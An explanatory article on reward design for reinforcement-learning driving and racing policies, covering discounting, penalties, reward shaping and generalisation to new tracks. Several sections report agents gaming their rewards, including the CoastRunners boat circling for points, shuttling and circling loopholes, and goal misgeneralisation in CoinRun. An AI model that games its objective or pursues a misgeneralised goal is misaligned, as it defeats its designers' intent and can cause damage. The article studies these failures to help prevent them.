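# Reward design and training tracks for driving policies learned by reinforcement learning

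## How a driving policy is trained, and the two ways it can fail on a new track

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the *reward* that rates the result, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. In driving, the program is a *policy*, a function (in practice a neural network) that turns what the car observes into steering, throttle and brake commands. An engineer defines the reward and chooses the practice tracks instead of writing rules for how to take a corner. Training tends to produce whatever driving earns the most reward on those tracks.

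Much of the research uses racing, in simulators or with one-tenth-scale model cars, because crashes do little damage and a lap is a clear test. A policy can become very fast on its training track and still run off a new track at the first bend.

### The training loop

In *Formula RL*, Remonda, Krebs and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to drive a race car in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. Each step of the training loop covers 200 milliseconds of driving. The policy first receives an observation, which consists of the car's speed, wheel rotation and engine revs, its angle to and distance from a reference line along the track, and 19 range readings. Each range reading gives the distance to the track edge in one direction, up to 200 metres. The policy then sets the steering, throttle and brake. The simulator computes where the car ends up and returns the next observation and a reward.

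That reward is the car's forward speed, scaled down as the car drifts from the reference line. A car that is on the line and pointing along it receives a reward equal to its speed. Hitting a wall reduces the reward in proportion to the damage. The attempt, or *episode*, ends when the car leaves the track, goes backwards, makes too little progress or reaches a maximum number of steps, and then a new one begins. Meanwhile, the learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to high reward more likely. The team ran 7,000 episodes on the harder tracks.

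Other projects use the same training loop with different components. In *Race to Recovery*, by Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026), the policy receives the curvature of the road ahead at five points half a metre apart, and the track width at the nearest and farthest of them. The reward is progress along the centreline, with a penalty for leaving the track. The policy chooses a steering angle and a speed 100 times a second, and it trained for 120 million steps, or about two weeks of continuous driving. In *Learn-to-Race*, Herman, Francis and colleagues gave their learning agent only a camera image, which a second network first compressed into a short list of numbers. Episodes end when two wheels leave the drivable area, when progress stalls, or when the car completes its laps.

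### Return, discounting and the end of an episode

Training maximises the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Later rewards are usually shrunk by a *discount factor* γ, a number no greater than 1, so that the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. In a three-step episode with γ = 0.9, a car that brakes for a bend receives 2 points at each step, for a return of 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.42. A car that stays at full throttle receives 3, then 3, then −10 when it hits the barrier, for a return of 3 + 2.7 − 8.1 = −2.4. With γ = 0.3, the same rewards give 2.78 for braking and 3.0 for crashing, so crashing has the higher return, because the penalty two steps away is multiplied by only 0.09.

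A γ of 0.3 is unrealistically low for training a car, but a higher γ can also discount a crash heavily if steps are short, because the discount applies at each step. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a crash one second ahead keeps about 95 per cent of its weight in a simulator with five steps a second and about 37 per cent in one with a hundred.

*Termination* matters for a related reason. After a crash ends the episode, the car can receive no more reward, and the algorithm should learn this. But a car that was driving well when the time limit ended the episode would have gone on receiving reward. Remonda and colleagues, like Ilie and colleagues, therefore use only the final reward after a crash, but at the time limit they add the algorithm's own estimate of the reward still to come. On a simple oval, Remonda and colleagues found that episode reward, averaged over ten training runs, reached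 a higher peak with this correction than without it.

The update itself follows one of a few standard recipes:

- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), the basis of *Formula RL*, trains a "critic" network to predict the return of an action and nudges the policy towards actions the critic rates higher. It learns from a large store of past driving.
- SAC (soft actor-critic), which Herman and colleagues used, also pairs a policy with a critic, and adds a bonus for varied actions so that the policy keeps exploring.
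- PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the choice of Ilie and colleagues, learns only from driving that the current policy has just done, and limits how far one update can move it.

### What can differ between training and use

The *training distribution* is the range of tracks, vehicles, physics and traffic that the policy encounters in training, and how often it encounters each. The policy may later drive badly in conditions that were absent from training or rare in it.

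A policy trained on one track layout may fail on another. Remonda and colleagues trained policies on Michigan, a near-oval that a car can lap without braking, and none of them finished a lap on the two more complex tracks. Policies trained on Aalborg, a technical circuit with sharp turns, did finish laps on the other two tracks, but slowly. The version given the most information took 107 seconds on the Forza track, compared with 73 seconds for a policy trained there. Even this result slightly overstates how well the policies transfer, because the team selected a policy partly on whether it could finish those other tracks. Strictly, an *unseen track* is one that has had no part in training or tuning, and *zero-shot* use means driving it with no further practice.

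The vehicle can change too. Ilie and colleagues note that their model car behaves differently as its battery drains and its tyres wear. Traffic can also differ from what the policy met in training. *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2025) describes training on 24 tracks for tenth-scale cars, made from six layouts in four widths each. The tracks vary a fair amount in shape, but the rival cars all follow one simple steering rule and have a top speed of 1.5 metres per second, against the learner's 2. A faster rival, or one that blocks, would be new to that policy on any of the 24 tracks.

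Most policies learn in a simulator, which only approximates tyres, motors and sensors. The choice of simulator can matter a good deal. *RoboRacer Arena* (2026) reports training the same kind of policy in three simulators. The tested policies from one completed no laps even in simulation, so only those from the other two were run on a physical car.

### Completion, crashes and lap time

Three measures are common in this field. The *lap completion rate* is the share of attempted laps that the car finishes without crashing or leaving the track. The *crash rate* is the share of attempts that end in a crash. *Lap time* is how long a completed lap takes.

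Lap time and completion rate can rank policies differently. On the physical car in *RoboRacer Arena*, the policy trained in the older F1TENTH Gym simulator set the faster best clean lap, 11.32 seconds against 12.16, and the paper describes a trade-off between peak pace and completing consecutive laps. Lap time is measured only on valid laps, so a policy that crashes on nine attempts in ten can still record an excellent time.

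A low crash rate also does not show that a car can drive. Herman and colleagues measured how much of a three-lap run each driver completed. Their SAC agent completed 31.1 per cent on its training track, which is most of one lap, and 11.8 per cent on a new track, even after an hour of practice there. It stopped about a third of the way round the new track, which kept it from going out of bounds, so it would seem safe if scored on crashes alone. Human experts completed every run on both tracks.

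### Two causes of the same accident

Suppose a reward gives 1 point for each metre the car advances along the centreline and subtracts 3 points each time it leaves the track. Leaving the track does not end the episode, and rewards are not discounted.

One car reaches a hairpin and drives straight across the grass on the inside. In ten seconds it advances 190 metres, measured along the centreline, and earns 187 points. Staying on the road would have taken it 150 metres, for 150 points. This is a *reward error*: the reward scores the unsafe behaviour above a safe alternative. The policy has correctly learned to maximise the reward, so better training would only make it cut the corner more reliably. A penalty of more than 40 points for the cut would make staying on the road score higher. If walls line the inside of every training bend, the car can't cut any of them, and the error may stay hidden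 until the policy drives on a track with grass.

A second car, trained with the same reward, comes to a left-hand bend and turns right into the gravel. It has covered 20 metres and receives the 3-point penalty, so it ends up with 17 points, whereas following the road would have earned 150. The reward ranks the two manoeuvres correctly, but the first bend on every training track went right, so nothing in training distinguished following the road from turning right at the first bend. This is a *generalisation failure*, in which the policy behaves unsafely in a situation unlike its training even though the reward scores that behaviour lower. Raising the penalty would not help this car, because turning right at the first bend never incurred the penalty in training.

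To tell the two failures apart, one can score both manoeuvres under the reward as written and see which scores higher. Some failures don't fit either type neatly. The car that stopped in *Learn-to-Race* had a reward for progress, so completing the lap would have scored higher than standing still, which rules out a simple reward error. But the car had also practised on that track for an hour, so the track was not new to it. Undertraining looks like at least part of the explanation.

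### Goal misgeneralisation

The second car resembles cases of *goal misgeneralisation* that AI safety researchers have studied in other settings. In these cases, a policy keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations and credits the term to Rohin Shah of DeepMind. Its best-known example is CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged enemies and jumped obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward in training as going for the coin.

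Losing competence is a different failure. An agent that falls into a pit or gets stuck against a wall is not pursuing any goal well, right or wrong. Langosco and colleagues also count a memorised route as a loss of competence, where a policy has learned one path from start to finish and acts at random once off it. They tested the distinction in a small grid world by asking whether a policy's path was better explained by pursuit of some goal or by a fixed rule with no goal. The probability that a path was goal-directed was above 0.99 for paths that led reliably to the wrong place and about 0.07 for the memorised route.

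By that standard, the right-turning car could be showing either kind of failure. If it is replaying a memorised sequence (three seconds straight, then steer right), it has lost competence, and it would probably also hit a traffic cone placed on its usual line. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) saw a racing drone turn right on a new course because its training course began with a right turn, and they attributed this to a memorised trajectory. If the car instead brakes properly for the bend, avoids the barriers, and follows a service road on the right at racing speed, the failure is goal misgeneralisation, because its skills are intact.

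For a failure to count as goal misgeneralization, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explicitly require in *Goal Misgeneralization* that the policy still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They provisionally define this as being able to learn the task there with much less training than learning from scratch would need. "Goal" describes the policy's behaviour and doesn't imply that the network contains a goal or wants anything. Their main example is an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a guide that took the spheres in the wrong order, it followed the guide skilfully and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

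Incompetence should be distinguished from pursuit of the wrong goal, partly because a policy that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than one with no skill. The two failures also need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if a policy plans ahead with a learned model of the world, a more accurate model should reduce incompetence but could make a misdirected policy worse, since it would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

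*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows formally how a wrong goal can survive training even when the reward is correct. The argument carries over easily to tracks. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and 1 per cent of training tracks open with a left-hand bend, a policy that always turns right first loses at most 0.01 of average return by doing so. If training can stop anywhere within 0.01 of the best possible score, that policy is an acceptable result. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and how often it does is an empirical question. Results from CoinRun are fairly encouraging, since placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Ilie and colleagues go much further for left and right bends, training equally on their track and its mirror image, in both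 directions, so that neither kind of bend is rare.

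## Choosing the reward terms for a racing policy

The goal in racing is a fast lap, but lap time makes a poor training signal. A policy would receive one number at the end of each lap, after hundreds or thousands of decisions, with no indication of which ones had slowed the car. In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020) replaced lap time with a proxy that the simulator can compute at every step, the distance the car has advanced. Later racing rewards mostly keep this pattern, combining a proxy for pace with penalties.

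### Progress along the centre line

The progress reward is r = p(t) − p(t−1). The simulator computes the position p by finding the point on the centre line nearest the car and measuring that point's distance along the line.

Without discounting, these differences add up over one lap to its length, however long it takes. Progress therefore rewards speed only indirectly, either because the episode lasts a fixed time and a faster car covers more ground, or because a discount factor makes early metres worth more than late ones. Fuchs and colleagues point out that a high discount factor brings the progress reward close to the real aim of a short lap time. A lower one makes it easier to credit individual actions, but it biases the policy against braking, as in the earlier three-step example. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (Vasco,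 Seno and colleagues, 2024) used a factor of 0.9896 with ten decisions a second, so a reward 6.6 seconds ahead counts half as much as an immediate one.

Measuring progress along the centre line also favours the inside of every bend, as Imamura, Seno and colleagues (2021) note in *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. On a hairpin whose centre line has a radius of 20 metres, a car 3 metres inside that line drives 53 metres but is credited with 63. The tighter path lowers the speed its tyres can hold by about 8 per cent, but each metre driven counts for 18 per cent more progress, so the car still gains reward faster on the inside.

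This bonus is useful while the car stays between the kerbs, because it favours short paths. But the progress term doesn't account for where the road ends, so the car that drove across the grass in the earlier hairpin example collected an even larger bonus. The term also doesn't penalise hitting walls or other cars, except to the extent that a collision slows the car down.

### Speed along the track, minus distance from the centre

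Another common reward pays for speed in the direction of the track and charges for straying from the middle. Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2021), in *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing*, write it as

r = β₁ V cos θ − β₂ d

where V is the car's speed as a fraction of its maximum, θ is the angle between the car's heading and the track's direction, and d is the distance from the centre line as a fraction of the track's width. They call it the cross-track and heading reward. The reward that Remonda and colleagues used in TORCS belongs to the same family.

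The weights β₁ and β₂ determine how strictly the policy must keep to the middle of the track. Evans and colleagues set them to 0.04 and 0.004. With these values, a car at the edge of the track loses only as much reward as it would if it slowed by 5 per cent of its top speed, so it is fairly free to use the full width.

A heavier distance term discourages fast cornering. A quick path through a bend normally starts wide, touches the inside and runs wide again, and the car loses reward for its distance from the centre at all three points. The speed term gives full reward for approaching a bend too fast to get round it, and the only correction comes when the car crashes and stops earning reward.

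### Using a racing line as the reference

A *racing line* is a precomputed path around the track that should give a fast lap. It usually comes with a target speed at each point. *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the minimum-curvature line. Its program starts with a line of points along the track and slides each point sideways, staying at least half a car's width from the edge, until the sum of the squared curvatures is as small as possible. Curvature is one divided by the radius of the bend, so minimizing it makes the bends as gentle as the track allows.

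The program calculates the speeds from the tyres' grip. With a sideways acceleration limit of 12 metres per second squared, a bend of radius 30 metres allows a speed of √(12 × 30), or about 19 metres per second. The program then works forwards along the line to keep the speeds within what the car can reach by accelerating, and backwards to leave room for braking. A car doing 50 metres per second must start braking about 89 metres before that bend.

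In 2021 Evans and colleagues compared six rewards on a simulated tenth-scale car. All six gave −1 for a crash and +1 for a completed lap. One added nothing else. Two added progress, measured along either the centre line or the minimum-curvature line, and two added the cross-track and heading reward, measured against the same two lines. The last added a steering penalty, −0.01 times the size of the steering angle, on the theory that the fastest path needs the least steering.

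A conventional path follower steered the car along the racing line, and the neural network added a correction to avoid obstacles. The team trained each network for 100,000 steps on one track, Porto. They then tested each network over 1,000 laps with three or four randomly placed obstacles, and also timed the cars on an empty track.

| Extra reward | Lap time, empty track (s) | Lap time, obstacles (s) | Laps completed, obstacles |
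|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 11.1 | 99.8% |
| Progress, centre line | 8.5 | 10.0 | 95.8% |
| Progress, racing line | 9.6 | 9.9 | 98.3% |
| Cross-track and heading, centre line | 9.5 | 9.4 | 99.9% |
| Cross-track and heading, racing line | 8.5 | 8.8 | 94.3% |
| Steering penalty | 9.8 | 10.2 | 97.0% |

With obstacles on the track, rewarding the policy for keeping close to the racing line produced the fastest laps but also the most failures. It saved 0.6 seconds a lap compared with rewarding it for keeping close to the centre line, but raised the number of failed laps from about 1 in 1,000 to 57 in 1,000. The centre-line reward is the better choice if safety matters, though the article's conclusion favours the racing-line reward.

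On the empty track, switching the reference to the racing line made the cross-track policy a second faster and the progress policy about a second slower. One plausible reason is that the cross-track reward pulls the car towards the reference, so a better reference gives a better path, whereas the progress reward only measures distance along the reference. Measuring along the racing line removes most of the bonus for cutting to the inside, because the racing line already runs there.

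The steering penalty did not produce the gentle curves the team hoped for. The car stayed in the middle of the road and took a long path through the corners. The penalty depends only on the steering at each moment, not on the car's position, so the policy gains little from moving wide before a bend.

These figures need some caution because every policy received the racing line through the path follower, including those with a centre-line reward. The network changed only the steering, so the comparison hardly tests whether a reward teaches a car to brake. On the empty track, the path follower alone lapped in 7.2 seconds, faster than with any of the networks. Each reward also has only one figure, which doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

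### Copying a classical controller's actions

Two years later the same team gave the policy control of speed as well, and used the racing line in a different way. Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2023), in *High-speed Autonomous Racing using Trajectory-aided Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare each action of the policy with the action that a classical controller would have chosen from the same position:

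r = 1 − |v(policy) − v(classical)| − |δ(policy) − δ(classical)|

Here v is the chosen speed and δ the steering angle. The classical controller steers towards a point a little way ahead on the racing line and takes its speed from the line's speed profile. The team multiplies r by 0.2 and sets negative values to zero. If the policy's speed differs from the controller's by 0.2 and its steering angle by 0.1, r is 0.7 and the policy receives 0.14. Crashes still earn −1 and completed laps +1.

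This reward encourages the policy to drive like the controller wherever the car is. That is an advantage over recorded demonstrations, which contain little about how to recover from positions the expert never reached. But the reward doesn't measure how quickly the car gets around the track, and a policy that safely brakes later than the controller loses reward. Once the differences add up to 1 or more, the reward stays at zero and gives the policy no signal about how to improve.

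Evans and colleagues used the F1Tenth simulator to compare the method with a cross-track and heading reward, defined as (speed / maximum speed) × cos θ minus the distance from the centre line. The policies received 20 current laser range readings and 20 from the previous time step. The team trained each policy for 100,000 steps, repeated every experiment with five random seeds and ran 20 test laps.

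The two rewards led to different completion rates when the speed limit was raised. On a track called ESP, with a maximum speed of 4 metres per second, the centre-line policy completed every lap. At 8 metres per second it completed none, while the trajectory-aided policy completed 40 per cent. The size of the gap at speeds between these is uncertain. At 6 metres per second, the completion rates on ESP were 60 and 50 per cent in one experiment, and more than 75 and less than 25 per cent in another.

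The speed traces explain the crashes. The centre-line policy drove at close to 6 metres per second almost everywhere, even in bends, where it slid. Its *slip angle*, the angle between where the car points and where it is going, regularly passed 15 degrees and reached more than 30. The simulator's tyre model is accurate only up to about 8 degrees, so the policy was relying on grip that a real car would not have. The trajectory-aided policy slowed for corners and kept its slip angle within about 10 degrees.

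The racing line may not be the only reason the trajectory-aided reward did better. As the formulas are written, one step at full speed along the centre line earns up to 1, which equals the size of the crash penalty, whereas the trajectory-aided reward never exceeds 0.2 a step. The same −1 for crashing is therefore at least five times as large relative to the reward for each step of good driving. How large a crash penalty needs to be is a separate question, so a fairer test would scale both rewards to the same maximum.

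### Whether a racing-line reward ties the policy to its track

The trajectory-aided method uses a racing line, which is specific to one track, only to compute the reward during training. The trained policy takes only range readings as input, so it can drive on a track even if nobody has computed a racing line for it.

Evans and colleagues trained policies on the GBR track and tested them on three others. Completion rates were lower than for policies tested on their own training tracks, but the trajectory-aided policy still had a much higher rate than the centre-line policy on all three. Since the rates fell for both policies, the drop seems to come more from training on a single track than from using a racing line.

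Rewarding a policy for matching the classical controller can also tie the policy to its training track. The controller follows a line computed from the whole map, while the laser readings reach only 10 metres, or 1.25 seconds of driving at 8 metres per second. Where the controller's action depends on a bend beyond that range, the policy can match it only by recognising the place from the shape of the walls, which does not help on another track. The experiment does not separate this effect from ordinary overfitting.

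Leng and colleagues use the racing line both as a source of reward and as an input. Their policy receives a map of its surroundings, 40 metres long and 14 wide, with the line drawn on it. The policy can drive on tracks it wasn't trained on, but somebody first has to map each new track and compute its racing line, and the policy needs a way to locate itself on the map.

Three of their reward terms come from the line:

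- Position earns 1/(1 + l²), where l is the distance from the line in metres.
- Speed earns 1 at the target speed and falls in a straight line to 0 when the car is stationary or at twice the target.
- Heading earns 1/(1 + Δ²), where Δ is the difference from the line's direction a little way ahead.

The weights are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. Paying for position and heading alone would invite the car to park on the line and collect both at every step. The speed term removes most of the attraction, and other terms penalise crawling and reward high speed. (Potential-based shaping, which pays only for changes in a score, is a more general defence against this kind of loophole.)

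A line computed with cautious assumptions about grip also limits a good policy's speed. Leng and colleagues therefore use the line's speeds as targets for the first 200,000 of 250,000 training steps, then replace them with the car's maximum speed. Switching at 100,000, 150,000 or 220,000 steps gave slower policies.

A policy trained with line-based rewards on a simulated Berlin street circuit, with a full-sized car, lapped that circuit in 53.9 seconds, against 62.4 for the trajectory-aided method of Evans and colleagues and 64.2 for a classical predictive controller. On the Modena circuit, which the policies had not driven in training, its lead over the trajectory-aided method shrank to about one second (45.5 against 46.5, with standard deviations of 2.4 and 3.8). A plain DDPG policy took 47.5 seconds. The policies trained with line-based rewards could clearly still drive on a new track,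 but they lost most of their advantage there. The Modena comparison covers speed, lap time and stability but not completion rate, so it is weaker evidence about safety.

Removing the guidance altogether raised the Berlin lap time to 115.3 seconds. This overstates the effect of the reward terms, because the team also removed the line from the inputs and kept a separate set of limits on how fast the car may rotate and slide. With those limits but no guidance, the policy seems to have learned to drive slowly. DDPG, which has no such limits, lapped Berlin in 63.6 seconds. With the guidance in place and the limits removed, the policy lapped in 46.1 seconds but broke the sliding limit about twice as often.

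### Penalties for walls, track limits and jerky steering

In the game Gran Turismo Sport, Fuchs and colleagues first found that rewarding progress alone produced policies that never braked. In sharp bends the car ground along the wall, which turned it without slowing it enough to matter. The team then tried a fixed penalty for touching a wall. A small penalty had no effect, and a large one led the policy to brake fully and stand still to avoid hitting the wall.

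What worked was a penalty that grows with the square of speed:

r = progress − c‖v‖² while the car touches a wall

Squaring the impact speed makes the penalty proportional to kinetic energy, so hitting a wall at 40 metres per second incurs 16 times the penalty of hitting it at 10. This probably helps the policy learn to brake gradually, because any braking before an impact reduces the penalty. A fixed penalty rewards braking only if the car avoids the wall entirely.

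A wall penalty alone does not deter corner-cutting where a track has no walls. GT Sophy, which Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) describe in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, also had penalties for leaving the course and losing traction. When the team removed the off-course penalty on the Maggiore track, the share of laps within the track limits fell from 98 to 90 per cent. Lap times also rose by about 0.6 seconds, so the penalty had not slowed the car on that track.

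Vasco and colleagues penalise the car at each step by the time it has just spent with at least three tyres outside the track limits, multiplied by its speed. This product is roughly the number of metres driven off the track. The penalty has a weight of 10, so if progress is also measured in metres, every metre off the track cancels ten metres of progress. The car in the earlier hairpin example gained 40 metres by crossing the grass, and this penalty would cancel that gain after 4 metres of grass.

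The definition lets the policy put two tyres over the line without penalty, and at Monza the trained policy drove closer to the track limits than the fastest human player. On a road with pedestrians on the kerb, a designer would have to set the limit elsewhere.

A network that picks a new steering angle ten times a second can flick the wheel from side to side, which does little harm in a simulator but a good deal in a real car. To discourage this, Vasco and colleagues penalise the size of every change in steering angle. They add a second penalty when two changes in a row go in opposite directions and each exceeds 0.014 radians (about 0.8 degrees), so a single firm correction doesn't trigger it. This second penalty is about 0.25 when both changes just pass the threshold, reaches 0.5 when their sizes add up to 0.034 radians, and approaches 1 as they grow further. Too much weight on either penalty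 would discourage the quick corrections that catch a slide.

### Rewards for racing against other cars

A policy rewarded for progress may not learn to overtake opponents. Wurman and colleagues found that if the car ahead was fast enough, the policy learned to follow it, because following earned plenty of progress reward without risking a collision. They added a passing reward proportional to the distance the car gains on each nearby opponent, with an equal penalty for distance lost.

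A reward for passing encourages the policy to push other cars, and collisions were the hardest part of the reward to write. Racing rules allow some contact and punish the driver at fault, but the game reports only that two cars have touched. The team tried several formulas for assigning blame. The more closely it tried to model fault, the more aggressive test drivers and race stewards judged the policies to be. For the final races, the team penalised any collision, whoever caused it, and added a further penalty for those that were probably unacceptable. Removing parts of these penalties made the car notably more aggressive. The cruder rule may have worked better because it had no exceptions for the policy to exploit.

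*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) combined the solo reward of Vasco and colleagues with opponent terms from GT Sophy. Its policy, like that of Vasco and colleagues, drove in Gran Turismo 7 using a 64-by-64-pixel camera image and the car's own motion sensors.

| Term | What it measures at each step | Weight, Vasco and colleagues | Weight, Lee and colleagues |
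|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | Advance along the centre line | 1 | 1 |
| Off course | −(time outside limits × speed) | 10 | 10 |
| Wall contact | −(time in contact × speed) | 10 | 20 |
| Steering change | −(size of change) | 3 | 0.5 |
| Steering reversal | About −0.25 to −1 for a zigzag, otherwise 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Passing | Distance gained on each nearby car | none | 3 |
| Car contact, by speed | −(speed difference)² | none | 0.5 |
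| Car contact, fixed | Constant penalty | none | 6 |

The weights determine how much contact is acceptable for a gain in position. Suppose distances are in metres and the constant penalty is 1 before weighting. One step of contact at a speed difference of 4 metres per second then brings a penalty of 6 + 0.5 × 16, or 14, while gaining 5 metres on one rival adds 15 to the reward. A bump that gained 5 extra metres would therefore increase the total reward, which would be a reward error in the sense of the previous section, unless the contact lasted longer than one step.

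Lee and colleagues' policy consistently won four-lap test races in which it started last, behind 19 cars driven by the game's built-in AI. On the Sarthe circuit, it spent more time in contact with other cars than a human champion did. The team attributes this to chance variation in the crowded first corner, where most collisions happen. A version of GT Sophy, which receives the exact positions of its rivals, touched them less there. This suggests that the policy's observations mattered as well as its rewards.

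### One policy for each car and track

The Gran Turismo results are records for particular pairings of car and track. Fuchs and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of three settings, which covered two cars and two track layouts, and beat the best human lap by 0.15, 0.04 and 0.62 seconds. Wurman and colleagues also report three pairings, and their training runs and practice situations were specific to each track, which suggests one policy per pairing. Vasco and colleagues trained for 4,000 epochs at Monza and 2,000 each at Tokyo and Spa, using a different car at each track. Lee and colleagues also used a single type of car in each of three scenarios.

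A policy with a carefully designed reward can still generalise poorly. When Vasco and colleagues ran their Monza policies at a different time of day, none could complete a lap, although the track, car and reward were the same. The policies handled less powerful unfamiliar cars better than more powerful ones, which probably reached speeds the policies had not encountered in training. Vasco and colleagues proposed training on various tracks and cars as the next step. A year later, Lee and colleagues still listed generalisation across cars, tracks and weather as future work.

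## Adding hints to the reward without creating loopholes

Lap time comes too late to guide individual decisions, so many of the terms in a racing reward are hints, such as a term for staying close to a racing line. Engineers call adding these hints *reward shaping*. It can greatly speed up training, but it can also change which policy earns the most reward, and training then leads away from the driving the designer intended.

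Delayed rewards are also a problem in driving. If a car earns a reward only for reaching an address 1 kilometre away, an untrained network will almost never earn it, because it steers more or less at random. Nearly every episode then returns zero whatever the car did, so the learning algorithm has almost no differences in reward to learn from.

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers work in CARLA, an open-source simulator of town driving, and lists 26 papers that reward the car for reaching its goal. It classes this reward as *sparse*, meaning it is zero at most time steps. *Dense* terms, such as a penalty for braking, give feedback far more often. Some designs fall between the two. One, mentioned in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024), also rewards the car at 40 and 60 per cent of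 the way to the goal.

Dense reward terms can be easy to exploit. For example, the CARLA review describes a small bonus for every time step without a collision. A parked car can collect this bonus indefinitely.

### A loop worked by hand

Suppose a reward gives 1 point for each metre the car moves forward along the track and subtracts nothing for reversing. A car that drives 5 metres forward and 5 metres back gains 5 points without making progress, and it can repeat this indefinitely. If a lap is 1,000 metres, and finishing it ends the episode and adds a bonus of 100 points, a car that drives the lap normally earns 1,100 points. A car that keeps driving back and forth exceeds that total on its 221st cycle.

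Discounting limits the total reward, but a policy can still get stuck shuttling. With 1 metre per time step and a discount factor of 0.99, shuttling forever returns about 51 points and a full lap nearly 100. A half-trained policy can't yet drive the lap, however. If it crashes at the first bend, 40 metres from the start, its return is about 33, so shuttling is an improvement and training may settle on it.

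Subtracting 1 point for each metre lost removes the gain, because the cycle then earns 5 − 5 = 0. The progress reward from the previous section, p(t) − p(t−1), already does this, since it is negative whenever the car moves backwards. Many road-driving rewards don't subtract anything for lost progress. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that a car can drive away from its destination and still collect a reward based on distance travelled or speed. They prefer to measure distance along the route, since the straight-line distance to the destination doesn't follow the roads.

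Researchers have known about this mistake since at least 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. Their reward did not penalise riding away from the goal, and the agent rode in circles (Klassen, 2016, lecture slides).

### The boat that never finished the race

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward through behaviour that the designer did not want. The best-known racing example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none directly for getting round the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well a boat raced.

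The agent found an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and knocked over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the course. On average it still scored 20 per cent more than human players.

This was a reward error, because looping earned more points than finishing. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. OpenAI had not added these hints, though. They came with the game, and its human players presumably wanted to win the race anyway. Rewarding each target only once per race would have prevented the looping, although the agent might still have made detours for targets.

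OpenAI suggested letting the agent imitate human players, having people rate its episodes, or inferring a sensible reward from many similar games. It warned that the last method could lead the agent to apply a wrong lesson in a new setting. For example, an agent trained on racing games with small off-road penalties might conclude that leaving the road is never serious.

### Hints that cancel out

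Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of hint that can't create such loops. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, as a rough estimate of how promising the state is. (A state is everything that determines what can happen next, such as the car's position and speed.) Moving from state s to state s′ then adds

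F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward, where γ is the discount factor used in training.

In the shuttling example, suppose the potential is the car's position in metres and each 5-metre leg takes one time step. With γ = 0.99, driving forward earns 0.99 × 5 − 0 = 4.95. Driving back earns 0.99 × 0 − 5 = −5, which is discounted to −4.95 because it comes one step later, so the cycle earns nothing in total. The formula needs γ because a plain difference in position would earn 5 − 0.99 × 5 = 0.05 points for the first cycle.

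The same cancellation happens along any path. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the sum for an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁ and so on up to s_N. The hints contribute

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Here γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Everything in the middle disappears, which leaves

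return with hints = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The starting term Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the car does. If the final term is zero, the hints change the return of every drive from that start by the same amount, so they can't affect how any two policies rank. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change to the reward, except rescaling all of it, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A designer needs to know more about the environment to rule this out.

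The final term is zero only if the designer sets it to zero. Grześ gives an example in which an episode can end in either of two states. The first has a real reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no real reward and a potential of 1,000. From a state with zero potential, and with γ = 0.99, entering the first gives a shaped reward of 109.9 and entering the second gives 990, so training favours the state with no real reward. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero at whatever state ends the episode.

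For a car whose potential is its distance along the track, that remedy subtracts this distance from the reward on the last step. A car that crashes 600 metres into the lap loses 600 points, which cancels the hints it has collected. Without the deduction, crashing at 600 metres could score better than stopping safely at 300. A car that finishes the lap has a similar deduction, so only the original reward can make finishing better than crashing. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) makes this point for goals in general.

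Both papers also apply the zero-potential rule to episodes that stop at a time limit. Algorithms that add an estimate of the remaining reward at that point, like the one Remonda and colleagues used, should not need the rule. With hints in the reward, a correct estimate of the future return is lower by Φ(s_N), which already cancels the final term.

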